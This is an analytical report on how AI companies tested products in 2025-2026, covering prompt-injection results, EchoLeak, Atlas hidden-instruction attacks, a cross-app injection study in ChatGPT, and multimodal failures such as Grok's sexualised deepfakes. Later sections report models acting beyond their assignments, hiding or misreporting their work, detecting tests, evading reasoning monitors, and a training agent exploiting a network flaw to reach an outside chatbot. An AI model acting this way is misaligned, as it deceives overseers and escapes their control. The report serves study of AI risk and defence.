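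Opus 5 did much better. Anthropic found that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for methods that the test didn't cover.

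The attacks behind Astra's Gray Swan score came from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in 2026, so the attackers couldn't adapt them to Astra's defences. A low score therefore shows resistance to known attacks, but a determined attacker might do better. The figures for Claude and ChatGPT may also involve different attacks or safeguards, so they don't reliably rank the two companies.

### A perfect score on an easy test

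OpenAI's older tests had become too easy to be useful. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on OpenAI's connector test in June 2026 and 91% on its function-calling test, which covers attacks that arrive through other tools. But the same model had a 27% failure rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. The connector score alone would have given a customer far too much confidence in the product.

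OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses in the company's models, partly because those models already scored near the maximum on common robustness tests. On August 3, more than five weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI added more prompt-injection results to it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct attacks by the user.

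By September, OpenAI had retired both the connector and function-calling tests, saying recent models had saturated them. On the new automated tests, resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, cutting the failure rate by about 94%.

However, Astra's result doesn't apply to every ChatGPT model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol, a related model, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If the two models were given the same test, Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra. Someone who connects a mailbox to Sol needs Sol's score, even if Astra gets more publicity.

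### Testing an agent that reads every email

OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents, more closely matched the finished product. Dots read new email as it arrives, so they process many more messages from strangers than a chatbot that opens the mailbox only when the user asks.

OpenAI tested the agent dots on 100 batches of 500 simulated emails, with 166 attacks in each batch. The automated attacker knew the agent's task, its tools and its rules for asking permission. It tried to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, the attacker refined a single email after each failure, using the agent's replies and actions as feedback. All 2,638 valid attempts failed.

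These are strong results, though the attempts weren't fully independent. Emails in one batch reached the same agent, which may treat the rest more cautiously after detecting a few attacks. If each batch counts as one attempt, zero failures in 100 batches would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per batch. All the attacks also came from versions of one automated attacker, which may miss tricks that a person would think of.

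Human testers posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents, and at first found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and repeated some of the tests, and the changes worked in those scenarios. Testers needed the whole product to find these faults, and OpenAI could fix them without retraining the model.

OpenAI launched dots with some known vulnerabilities. It considered this acceptable because the remaining attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. That judgement may be reasonable, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI gives no success rate for these attacks.

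### Why a 1% success rate still matters

If an attacker sends 100 different malicious emails to someone whose chatbot reads them all, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each email's chance were 0.21%, the average failure rate in OpenAI's tests of Astra, the result would be about 19%.

Real attempts on one target are correlated, like repeated tries at a benchmark task. At Opus 4.6's first-attempt success rate of 17.8%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time, but 200 real attempts did so only 78.6% of the time. A formula that assumes independent attempts can therefore overstate the danger to any one user, especially if the attacker keeps sending variations of the same trick.

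A 1% success rate is less comforting for a company with millions of customers. If an attacker sends one email to each of 100,000 connected mailboxes, that rate means about 1,000 successful attacks on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Spam filters and monitoring would stop some of them, but the attacker needs only a few valuable victims.

A new feature can cancel out the whole safety gain from a better model by exposing it to more attacks. OpenAI cut the failure rate about eighteenfold with Astra, but if an always-on agent reads eighteen times as many malicious messages as the older chatbot did, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same.

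### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and calendars. In 2025, the security firm Aim Security revealed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker make Copilot leak internal data by sending a malicious email. Cross notes that the attack required no user interaction, so training employees to avoid suspicious links wouldn't have helped.

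Researchers had described this general kind of attack in February 2023, before Microsoft began selling Copilot to large businesses that November. Microsoft's tests before launch therefore either did not cover this route or covered it without finding the flaw. A test of the underlying GPT model alone could easily have missed the flaw, because the leak also depended on how Copilot searched company data and handled links in its answers.

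Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by the time it became public in June, so customers had nothing to install. Five months is a long time to leave such a flaw open, though Microsoft said it had affected no customers.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, so about 170 such breaches would reach the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's governance framework.

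### Hidden instructions in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025. Several security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the browser's agent, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI could have foreseen this attack route. Its ChatGPT agent, released three months earlier, also combined a browser with access to Google Drive, and hiding an instruction in a document is about the simplest form of indirect injection. The demonstrations don't prove that OpenAI failed to test for such attacks, since a new wording can work even against a well-tested agent.

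In December, two months after customers began using the Atlas browser, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on the browser's agent and gave it a new model trained against attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported that OpenAI made these changes after its own testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection. Because the update responded to that discovery, its date doesn't show how long the researchers' attacks kept working.

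OpenAI's tests in this period may have relied too much on attacks it already knew. In the system card for GPT-5.2, also released that December, OpenAI described testing the model against "known prompt injection attacks". The automated attacker it introduced the following July was a clear improvement because it could search for new attacks.

### Apps that influence one another

Third-party apps create a different problem, because the attacker may be a service the user chose to connect. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) studied the apps that run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's directory of these apps grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026.

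All the apps in a conversation share what the researchers call a flat context, in which the model reads text from the user and every app together. A user can therefore find a flight with one app and add it to a calendar with another. But the model can't reliably tell who wrote what, so one app can leave an instruction that affects how the model uses another.

To test this, Wang, Jha and Lin built a malicious app for finding tourist attractions and a harmless one for booking hotels. In one attack, the user asked about Tokyo and got a normal list of attractions. When the user later asked for a hotel, ChatGPT searched in Osaka. The hotel app ran the search it received, so the user would probably blame the hotel app or assume ChatGPT had made a mistake. In another attack, ChatGPT used the hotel app without a request from the user.

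Both attacks worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording. The attacks required only features that OpenAI documents for developers, but two undocumented settings made them stronger by giving the app's text higher priority than the user's and hiding it from view. On GPT-5.5 Thinking, the researchers also tried other ways of getting an app's text into the conversation, and the model resisted every attempt that used one of them. Better training can evidently help, but it didn't protect the whole shared conversation.

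The experiment has limits. The researchers ran several conversations for each model and attack, and report that the attacks succeeded but not how often. They used their own accounts and a very simple hotel app, and never submitted the malicious app for review. They found no third-party app using the undocumented settings in the code they could analyse, so the weakness had no known victims.

None of the published tests described above was designed to show whether one connected app can misuse another. The connector test on which Sol later scored 100% evidently gave little warning of such misuse. The researchers needed only two apps to find the flaw, because it lay in the platform and not in a particular combination of apps. They didn't have to test all 393,828 possible pairs among the 888 apps.

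They reported the flaw to OpenAI on March 9, 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty, the programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, because it treated prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. In May, apps could still use the undocumented settings. A company can fix flaws that its bounty doesn't cover, and this attack changed a hotel search without stealing any data. But the flaw depended on both the model and the software around it, and a programme that separates the two can leave it unclear who should handle such a report.

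### Who tests a third-party app

A developer builds an app and usually runs part of it on their own servers. OpenAI reviews the app before adding it to the directory. After a user connects it once, ChatGPT can use it in later conversations, even when the user hasn't asked for it by name.

OpenAI's app review might well stop a crude attack, but Wang, Jha and Lin argue that it can't be relied on to stop a careful attacker. During a conversation, an app can send ChatGPT text from the developer's server, and the developer can change that text after the app is approved. Reviewers would also have to judge what an ordinary-looking sentence might make the model do later. The researchers add that OpenAI hasn't published security criteria for its reviews comparable to Apple's or Google's.

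Reviewers also have many apps to check. The directory gained 369 in March 2026, about 12 a day. If OpenAI had to test each one as thoroughly as it tests its own agents, developers would probably wait much longer for approval, and OpenAI would still need to catch changes made to the apps after approval.

OpenAI could make some improvements with little disruption. It could block the undocumented settings, which the researchers say would not remove any documented function. It could also label messages that come from apps and ask the user before ChatGPT uses one app because of text from another. Removing the messaging feature would be more disruptive, though perhaps less than the researchers suggest, since only 75 of the 888 apps used it. Even then, apps could influence the model through the ordinary results they return.

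A stronger fix would give each app a separate conversation with the model and check whatever that conversation returns. This would make it harder to combine apps, and being able to combine them is much of their appeal. Wang, Jha and Lin expect the same trade-off at Google and Anthropic, whose products are moving towards similar designs, although they didn't test those products.

### Reducing a risk that testing can't remove

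According to Fortune, OpenAI says some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist. Anthropic treats even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. Companies therefore combine several defences. Microsoft, for example, marks outside text as untrusted and uses separate filters to detect attacks, while other measures limit the damage if one succeeds, according to PYMNTS.

This position makes technical sense because a language model has to read a message to judge it, and the message can influence that judgement. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness. An ordinary operating system avoids this problem because it can check whether one app has permission to contact another without following anything written in the message. AI companies can make attacks rarer and less damaging, but no known test can prove that every possible message is safe.

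That doesn't excuse flaws with simple fixes, such as a setting that lets an app hide its instructions, and it doesn't show that a particular product was ready to launch. A company could decide in advance what attack success rate it will accept for each kind of action, with a much stricter limit for sending money than for searching for hotels. It could then publish the results for the finished product.

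Asking the user before risky actions is one of the most direct ways to limit the damage, but it conflicts with what companies are selling, since people use always-on agents partly to avoid approving every step. OpenAI also tested dots that were instructed never to ask permission, and reports that its revised rules fixed the problems in the scenarios it tried.

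## Voice, image and video features: how they were tested and what went wrong

A refusal test for a text chatbot needs little more than a list of written prompts. Voice, image and video features also need tests for things that aren't present in text, such as how a person speaks or whether a generated face is that of a real person. OpenAI did much of this testing before it released GPT-4o's voice mode, while xAI seems to have done far less before it made photos on X easy to edit.

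### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT on May 13, 2024, the day it launched GPT-4o. Users could soon type to the new model, but the voice mode reached a small group of Plus subscribers only on July 30, 78 days after the demonstration, and most paying users in late September. OpenAI had postponed the first release by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content and to prepare its servers. By contrast, it had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests into one week before the text launch.

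ChatGPT's older voice feature used separate programs to turn speech into text and back. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o processes text, sound and images in one neural network. It can therefore detect a speaker's accent or tone and produce sounds that text filters weren't built to catch.

More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for new problems in four rounds. In the first round, ten people tested an early version that could answer only one question at a time. Each of the last two rounds had 65 testers. In the final round, they talked to the model in real time through ChatGPT's iPhone app, so they were testing something close to the finished product.

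In OpenAI's testing, the model on rare occasions began imitating the user's voice without being asked. Someone could also use this ability deliberately to impersonate another person. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and added a separate detector that checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. The detector caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and OpenAI acknowledged that the detector cut off more conversations than necessary in other languages.

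The red teamers' findings also led to tests of whether GPT-4o would identify strangers by their voices or guess personal traits such as a speaker's intelligence. An early version correctly refused to identify a speaker 83% of the time, and the released version 98% of the time. Accuracy on questions about personal traits rose from 60% to 84%.

### Turning text tests into speech

To test GPT-4o's voice feature, OpenAI reused its large collections of written safety tests. It converted each prompt to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech program, played the audio to GPT-4o and usually scored only the words of the reply.

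| Result | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided an unsafe answer | 95% | 93% |
| Avoided an unnecessary refusal | 81% | 82% |

OpenAI concluded that the model's training to refuse harmful requests in writing carried over well to speech. That seems right, although unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%, a relative increase of two-fifths. Because OpenAI rounded the scores, the true increase could be between about a fifth and two-thirds.

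Converting written tests to speech takes little work and allows a direct comparison between text and voice. But a synthetic voice reads every prompt clearly, usually with no background noise or other speakers. OpenAI pointed out that real users differ in intonation, and that background noise or a second speaker might change how the model behaves. Some written prompts, such as equations and computer code, don't convert well to speech. Scoring only the words of the reply also misses sound effects or a sudden change of voice.

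Recorded prompts are also a poor test of interruptions, because each one ends before the model starts to answer. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that the model's safety behaviour weakened when users interrupted it, and when the audio was noisy, echoing or of poor quality. The converted tests covered few of these conditions, and OpenAI's remedies were missing or unfinished when it published the card. OpenAI also tested 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no overall difference in safety behaviour.

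The product's filters had a similar limitation. OpenAI ran its existing text filter on transcripts of what the user and the model said, so the filter couldn't distinguish a joke from a threat if only the tone differed.

Most of the dangerous-capability tests used text, and so did the METR and Apollo assessments, which came after the text launch. This is reasonable for biology or hacking, where a spoken answer contains the same knowledge as a written one. Persuasion is different, so OpenAI tested it in speech with more than 3,800 people in the US. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with humans. Little of the effect remained a week later.

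OpenAI rated the risk of persuasion as low for voice and marginally medium for text. This is some evidence that voice isn't especially persuasive, but the two experiments measured different kinds of opinions, and neither covered months of conversation with the same chatbot. OpenAI had also noticed testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and promised more research. The following April, OpenAI launched an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and its release tests still didn't measure sycophancy.

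### Sora 2 and other people's faces

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates realistic video with sound, on September 30, 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports that internal red teamers looked for new problems and that the company evaluated specific types of harmful content. Sora's filters scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, with stricter limits for videos that appear in its social feed.

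OpenAI knew that people might use Sora to make deceptive videos of others. It limited the number of initial invitations and restricted uploads of all videos and of photorealistic images of people. Users could appear in videos through a feature called cameo, which let them record themselves and decide who could use their likeness.

Complaints followed within weeks. Users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in October OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting him at his estate's request. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same protection. The actor Bryan Cranston complained that Sora had reproduced his voice and appearance without permission. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards and expressed regret.

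Both complaints were about likeness, but they had different causes. Cranston hadn't agreed to appear, so the product had failed to enforce OpenAI's own rule, and a good filter test might have caught it. The King videos exposed a gap in the rule itself, because OpenAI had chosen to allow historical figures. A filter that enforced the policy perfectly would still have let those videos through. Finding the gap before launch required asking whether the policy was acceptable, which King's family could have answered quickly.

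OpenAI later relaxed one of its original limits by letting users turn photos of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people shown had consented. It described the change in *Creating with Sora safely*, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates to March 23, 2026. The company promised particularly strict filters and permanent watermarks for such videos. The cameo system had required the person depicted to take part, but an attestation records only the user's claim, so a user can upload a photo of someone without that person's knowledge.

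### Grok's image editing

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The button sent the user to Grok's website, where Grok would alter the picture, and the user could then post the result on X.

The button made an existing ability much easier to find. Users had been able to ask the @Grok account on X to edit images since about April 2025. In July, xAI gave Grok a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. This timeline comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law.

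By December 28, X and xAI knew that people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children without their consent. The companies told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words.

### What the companies had assessed

X had written a privacy impact assessment for Grok's previous image model but didn't update it to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It considered a separate assessment unnecessary because the account was just another way to reach existing features.

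The commissioner disagreed because @Grok posts its pictures in public threads, while pictures made on Grok's website stay private unless the user shares them. A test of the image model alone would not have revealed this difference. Most of the rules for frontier models described earlier would not have addressed it either, since neither the button nor the public account required a new model.

xAI's assessment did mention that someone could use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it considered the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk because of the existing safeguards. These included filters for words such as "child", lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a limit on queries from people who hadn't logged in. A fingerprint list can't recognise a picture that Grok has just created, and the query limit does nothing about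 users who log in. xAI also failed to consider that large numbers of people might misuse the feature at once.

The commissioner found that the companies had released the feature without properly assessing its risks. Privacy assessments are different from red-teaming reports, however. X said it had also carried out a security assessment when it integrated Grok, and the companies may have run other tests that they haven't published.

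Outsiders had warned them too. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) led 15 groups in asking the authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, which had just expanded from premium subscribers to all users. The groups cited a reviewer who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt, without asking for nudity. The tool didn't then offer its "spicy" option for uploaded photos of real people. *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), which the federation sent on January 5, noted that the earlier app had made it somewhat harder to use real photos.

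The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who sued in November 2026, allege that the companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The New York Times (2026) noted that X's head of product announced record engagement on January 6, without mentioning the images. This fits a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, and X says users deliberately bypassed its protections. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, the team could hardly have tested every new feature thoroughly.

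### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from December 29 (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), which implies a total of about 3 million. The centre also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children.

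With a sample this large, the sampling error in the total is only about 30,000. The estimate for images of children is less precise because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could mean the true figure is between roughly 18,500 and 27,500. Classification is the larger source of uncertainty, since a small change in the definition of "sexualised" could change the total by hundreds of thousands. Some of the images may also show invented people or consenting adults, so 3 million isn't an estimate of the number of illegal images.

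The New York Times put the number at 1.8 million or more. Its count covered nine days and only images of women, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the higher one. A third group, AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 images from the last week of December. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

X's own figures are much less informative. By March 6, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in its separate app, which would also make it hard to show that it had fixed the problem.

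### The paywall and the other repairs

On January 8, eleven days after the companies began responding, xAI limited the @Grok account's image generation to paid X subscribers and blocked requests to @Grok for sexualised pictures of real people. It extended the block to its other Grok services on January 14.

The paywall may have reduced the number of images, and it tied requests to paying accounts, but it didn't make any single request safer. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the tool must still allow or refuse each edit. Virginia alleges that people kept producing abusive images after the restriction. The first paywall covered only @Grok. xAI later stopped non-paying users from generating images in the main image section of its app and limited them elsewhere.

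AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10% by mid-January. X told the Canadian commissioner that violations had fallen by about half but didn't say from what number. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That finding weakens the companies' explanation, because a user who mentions the lack of consent isn't disguising the request.

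### What regulators have found

Canada's privacy commissioner reported on June 11, 2026, that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent, and that they could have built a safer tool at comparable cost. He recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and a formal process for anticipating the privacy risks of new products. The commissioner acknowledged the new safeguards but considered the complaint unresolved because the companies hadn't shown that the safeguards worked.

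Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in January, partly to check whether the company updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The duty to update the assessment can apply even to a new button. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The investigation is still open, and Ofcom has made no provisional finding. If it finds a violation, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

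The European Commission is also still investigating. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act without assessing Grok in any of them. One report classified the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Virginia and Oregon cases haven't been decided.

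### Testing the picture as well as the prompt

If a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful picture, a test has to examine the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes how the company, for its newer image generator, moved from matching content against a list of forbidden categories to judging whether the actual output could do harm. OpenAI based the change on how harms had appeared in the live product, and it runs several sets of tests for high-risk content involving minors.

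This should make the tests more realistic, but it also makes progress harder to measure. A better score on the new test might reflect a safer product or just a different definition of harm. The same problem affects comparisons between images and text, because "harmful output" means something different for a picture than for a paragraph. GPT-4o's converted tests missed a lot, but at least the model received the same requests in their original and converted forms.

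### Comparing the three cases

| | GPT-4o's voice mode | Sora 2 | Grok's image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known testing or assessment | Outside red teamers, converted text tests and a voice detector | Internal red teamers and tests by type of content | Privacy assessments that left out @Grok |
| Staging | Small group first, wider release two months later | Invitations and limits on uploads | Button added on X over two days |
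| Failure | Voice imitation, found in testing; weaker safety with noise and interruptions | Videos of King and Cranston | Mass production of sexualised images |
| Repair | Detector in place at release; noise problem unsolved | New rights for estates and stronger safeguards | Paywall, blocked requests and new filters; effectiveness unproven |

Two of the three features, Sora and Grok, caused public scandals, but this doesn't show how often multimodal features fail. Both are well documented because people complained about them. If companies released 20 comparable features in the same period and only these two failed, the failure rate would be 10%, and with 200 it would be 1%. Nobody has a complete list of launches, and failures in private conversations may never become public.

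The comparison can't isolate the effect of testing either, because Grok's image feature would have been more dangerous even with equally good tests. A voice mode usually has one listener, while @Grok published its pictures on a social network full of photos of strangers.

The cases are better evidence of what companies did about risks they had already identified than of how well they predicted harm. A long list of possible harms often includes the one that later occurs, so xAI's brief mention of sexual exploitation proves little by itself. But outsiders had shown in August that the tool produced nude videos of a real celebrity, and four months later xAI made it easier to edit photos of anyone on X. Laws against child abuse images restrict how companies can test for that harm, but they don't prevent a company from asking a few adult volunteers for ordinary photos and checking whether the new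 button can produce undressed images of them.

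## Launches delayed, restricted or withdrawn

xAI made photo editing easier despite public warnings. In 2026, other companies did hold some products back, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own safety tests. Not every delay is evidence of caution, though, because regulation, government pressure and a shortage of computing power can also postpone a launch.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

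On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and did more testing of its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right protections were in place.

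Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, while it studied smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

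OpenAI wrote that new precautions to secure its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring its models, another of the precautions, adds about 20% to the computing power they use.

But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. One of its models had just broken into Hugging Face, and a company whose models attack other businesses risks lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to that incident, although in its own statement it gave the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as its two reasons for urgency. Fortune noted that OpenAI's framework already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, so a written rule may have made the decision easier.

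Astra went on sale on September 3 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), 27 days after the warning. Neither of OpenAI's August statements gives its original planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned the model was released.

Before the launch, OpenAI added a relevant test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the product's safeguards, and Astra never did. But on September 28, the UK AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and put malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed to detect that it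 was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. Its perfect score on OpenAI's test, which was inspired by one incident, was therefore weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: the model took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in both respects.

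OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest known case of an alignment test stopping a commercial launch. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the decision left OpenAI without the new model at its conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

Jackson pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, anticipating the objection that the cancellation was good publicity because a model too dangerous to release sounds powerful. Some of Anthropic's investors had also wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A reputation for deception is also bad publicity for an agent that customers are supposed to trust with their files.

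OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to sell the agent, because customers would eventually have noticed that it exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Cancelling the launch shows that OpenAI will hold back a product with this kind of fault, but it is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a popular product that mainly endangers people who don't use it.

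OpenAI also had other new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before. A company with many products has more to test, but it may also lose less by cancelling one launch.

A pause in training may also have affected the schedule. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Jain blamed the test results for the cancellation, but if the pause covered GPT-6.1, it also left OpenAI less time to retrain the model for an October launch.

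The academics who commented on the decision welcomed it, but several wanted someone other than the company to make such decisions. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight. Baronchelli noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson considered it negligent to rely on any private company for this, since a competitor may not show the same restraint. Outsiders couldn't check the test results or the standard the model had failed to meet, so OpenAI's decision doesn't settle whether companies can be relied on.

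### What a model must now pass, and GPT-6.2

On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it explained its approach to later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model starts in a sealed research environment, then goes to employees for ordinary work, and finally to customers. At each step, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review. The table summarises the requirements as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

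| Before the model reaches | OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Employees, for ordinary work | Tests for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions; replays of past coding sessions; tests of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour; the public product's filters against cyber and biological misuse |
| Customers | More alignment and safety tests; a system card; for frontier models, automated attacks; for the most capable models, outside testing and a check of alerts from internal use |

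The alerts from internal use are a useful addition because employees give the model real work instead of a test it might detect. But internal use also gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Because of that risk, OpenAI tests alignment before internal use begins.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. However, 日本時事新聞 mentions no pass marks or minimum number of days, so careful readers could still disagree about whether a particular model should pass.

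OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, the day before it published this account. If it had released GPT-6.1 in October as planned, customers would have had an upgrade 17 to 47 days earlier. The new Astra reached Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and developers on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), whereas GPT-6 Astra had first gone to a limited set of organisations.

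OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also came out on launch day. The company rated both models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical risks, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The new Astra was the first model OpenAI released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card's main findings. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak, which OpenAI partly fixed by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. The new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

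GPT-6.2's failure to mention obstacles resembles one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1's cancellation. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, but press accounts of the cancelled model gave no scores, so outsiders can't measure any improvement. The comparison matters more because OpenAI had said it would build future GPT-6 versions on GPT-6.1's base. If GPT-6.2 uses that base, a comparison would help show how much the extra training changed.

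Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores from a more capable model mean that safety is falling behind, partly because the tests become more misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 5% overall. If its successor recognises 80%, the figure falls to 2%, even though its behaviour in real use is unchanged. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable findings, but those findings make the unchanged scores less reassuring.

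### One model with two sets of safeguards

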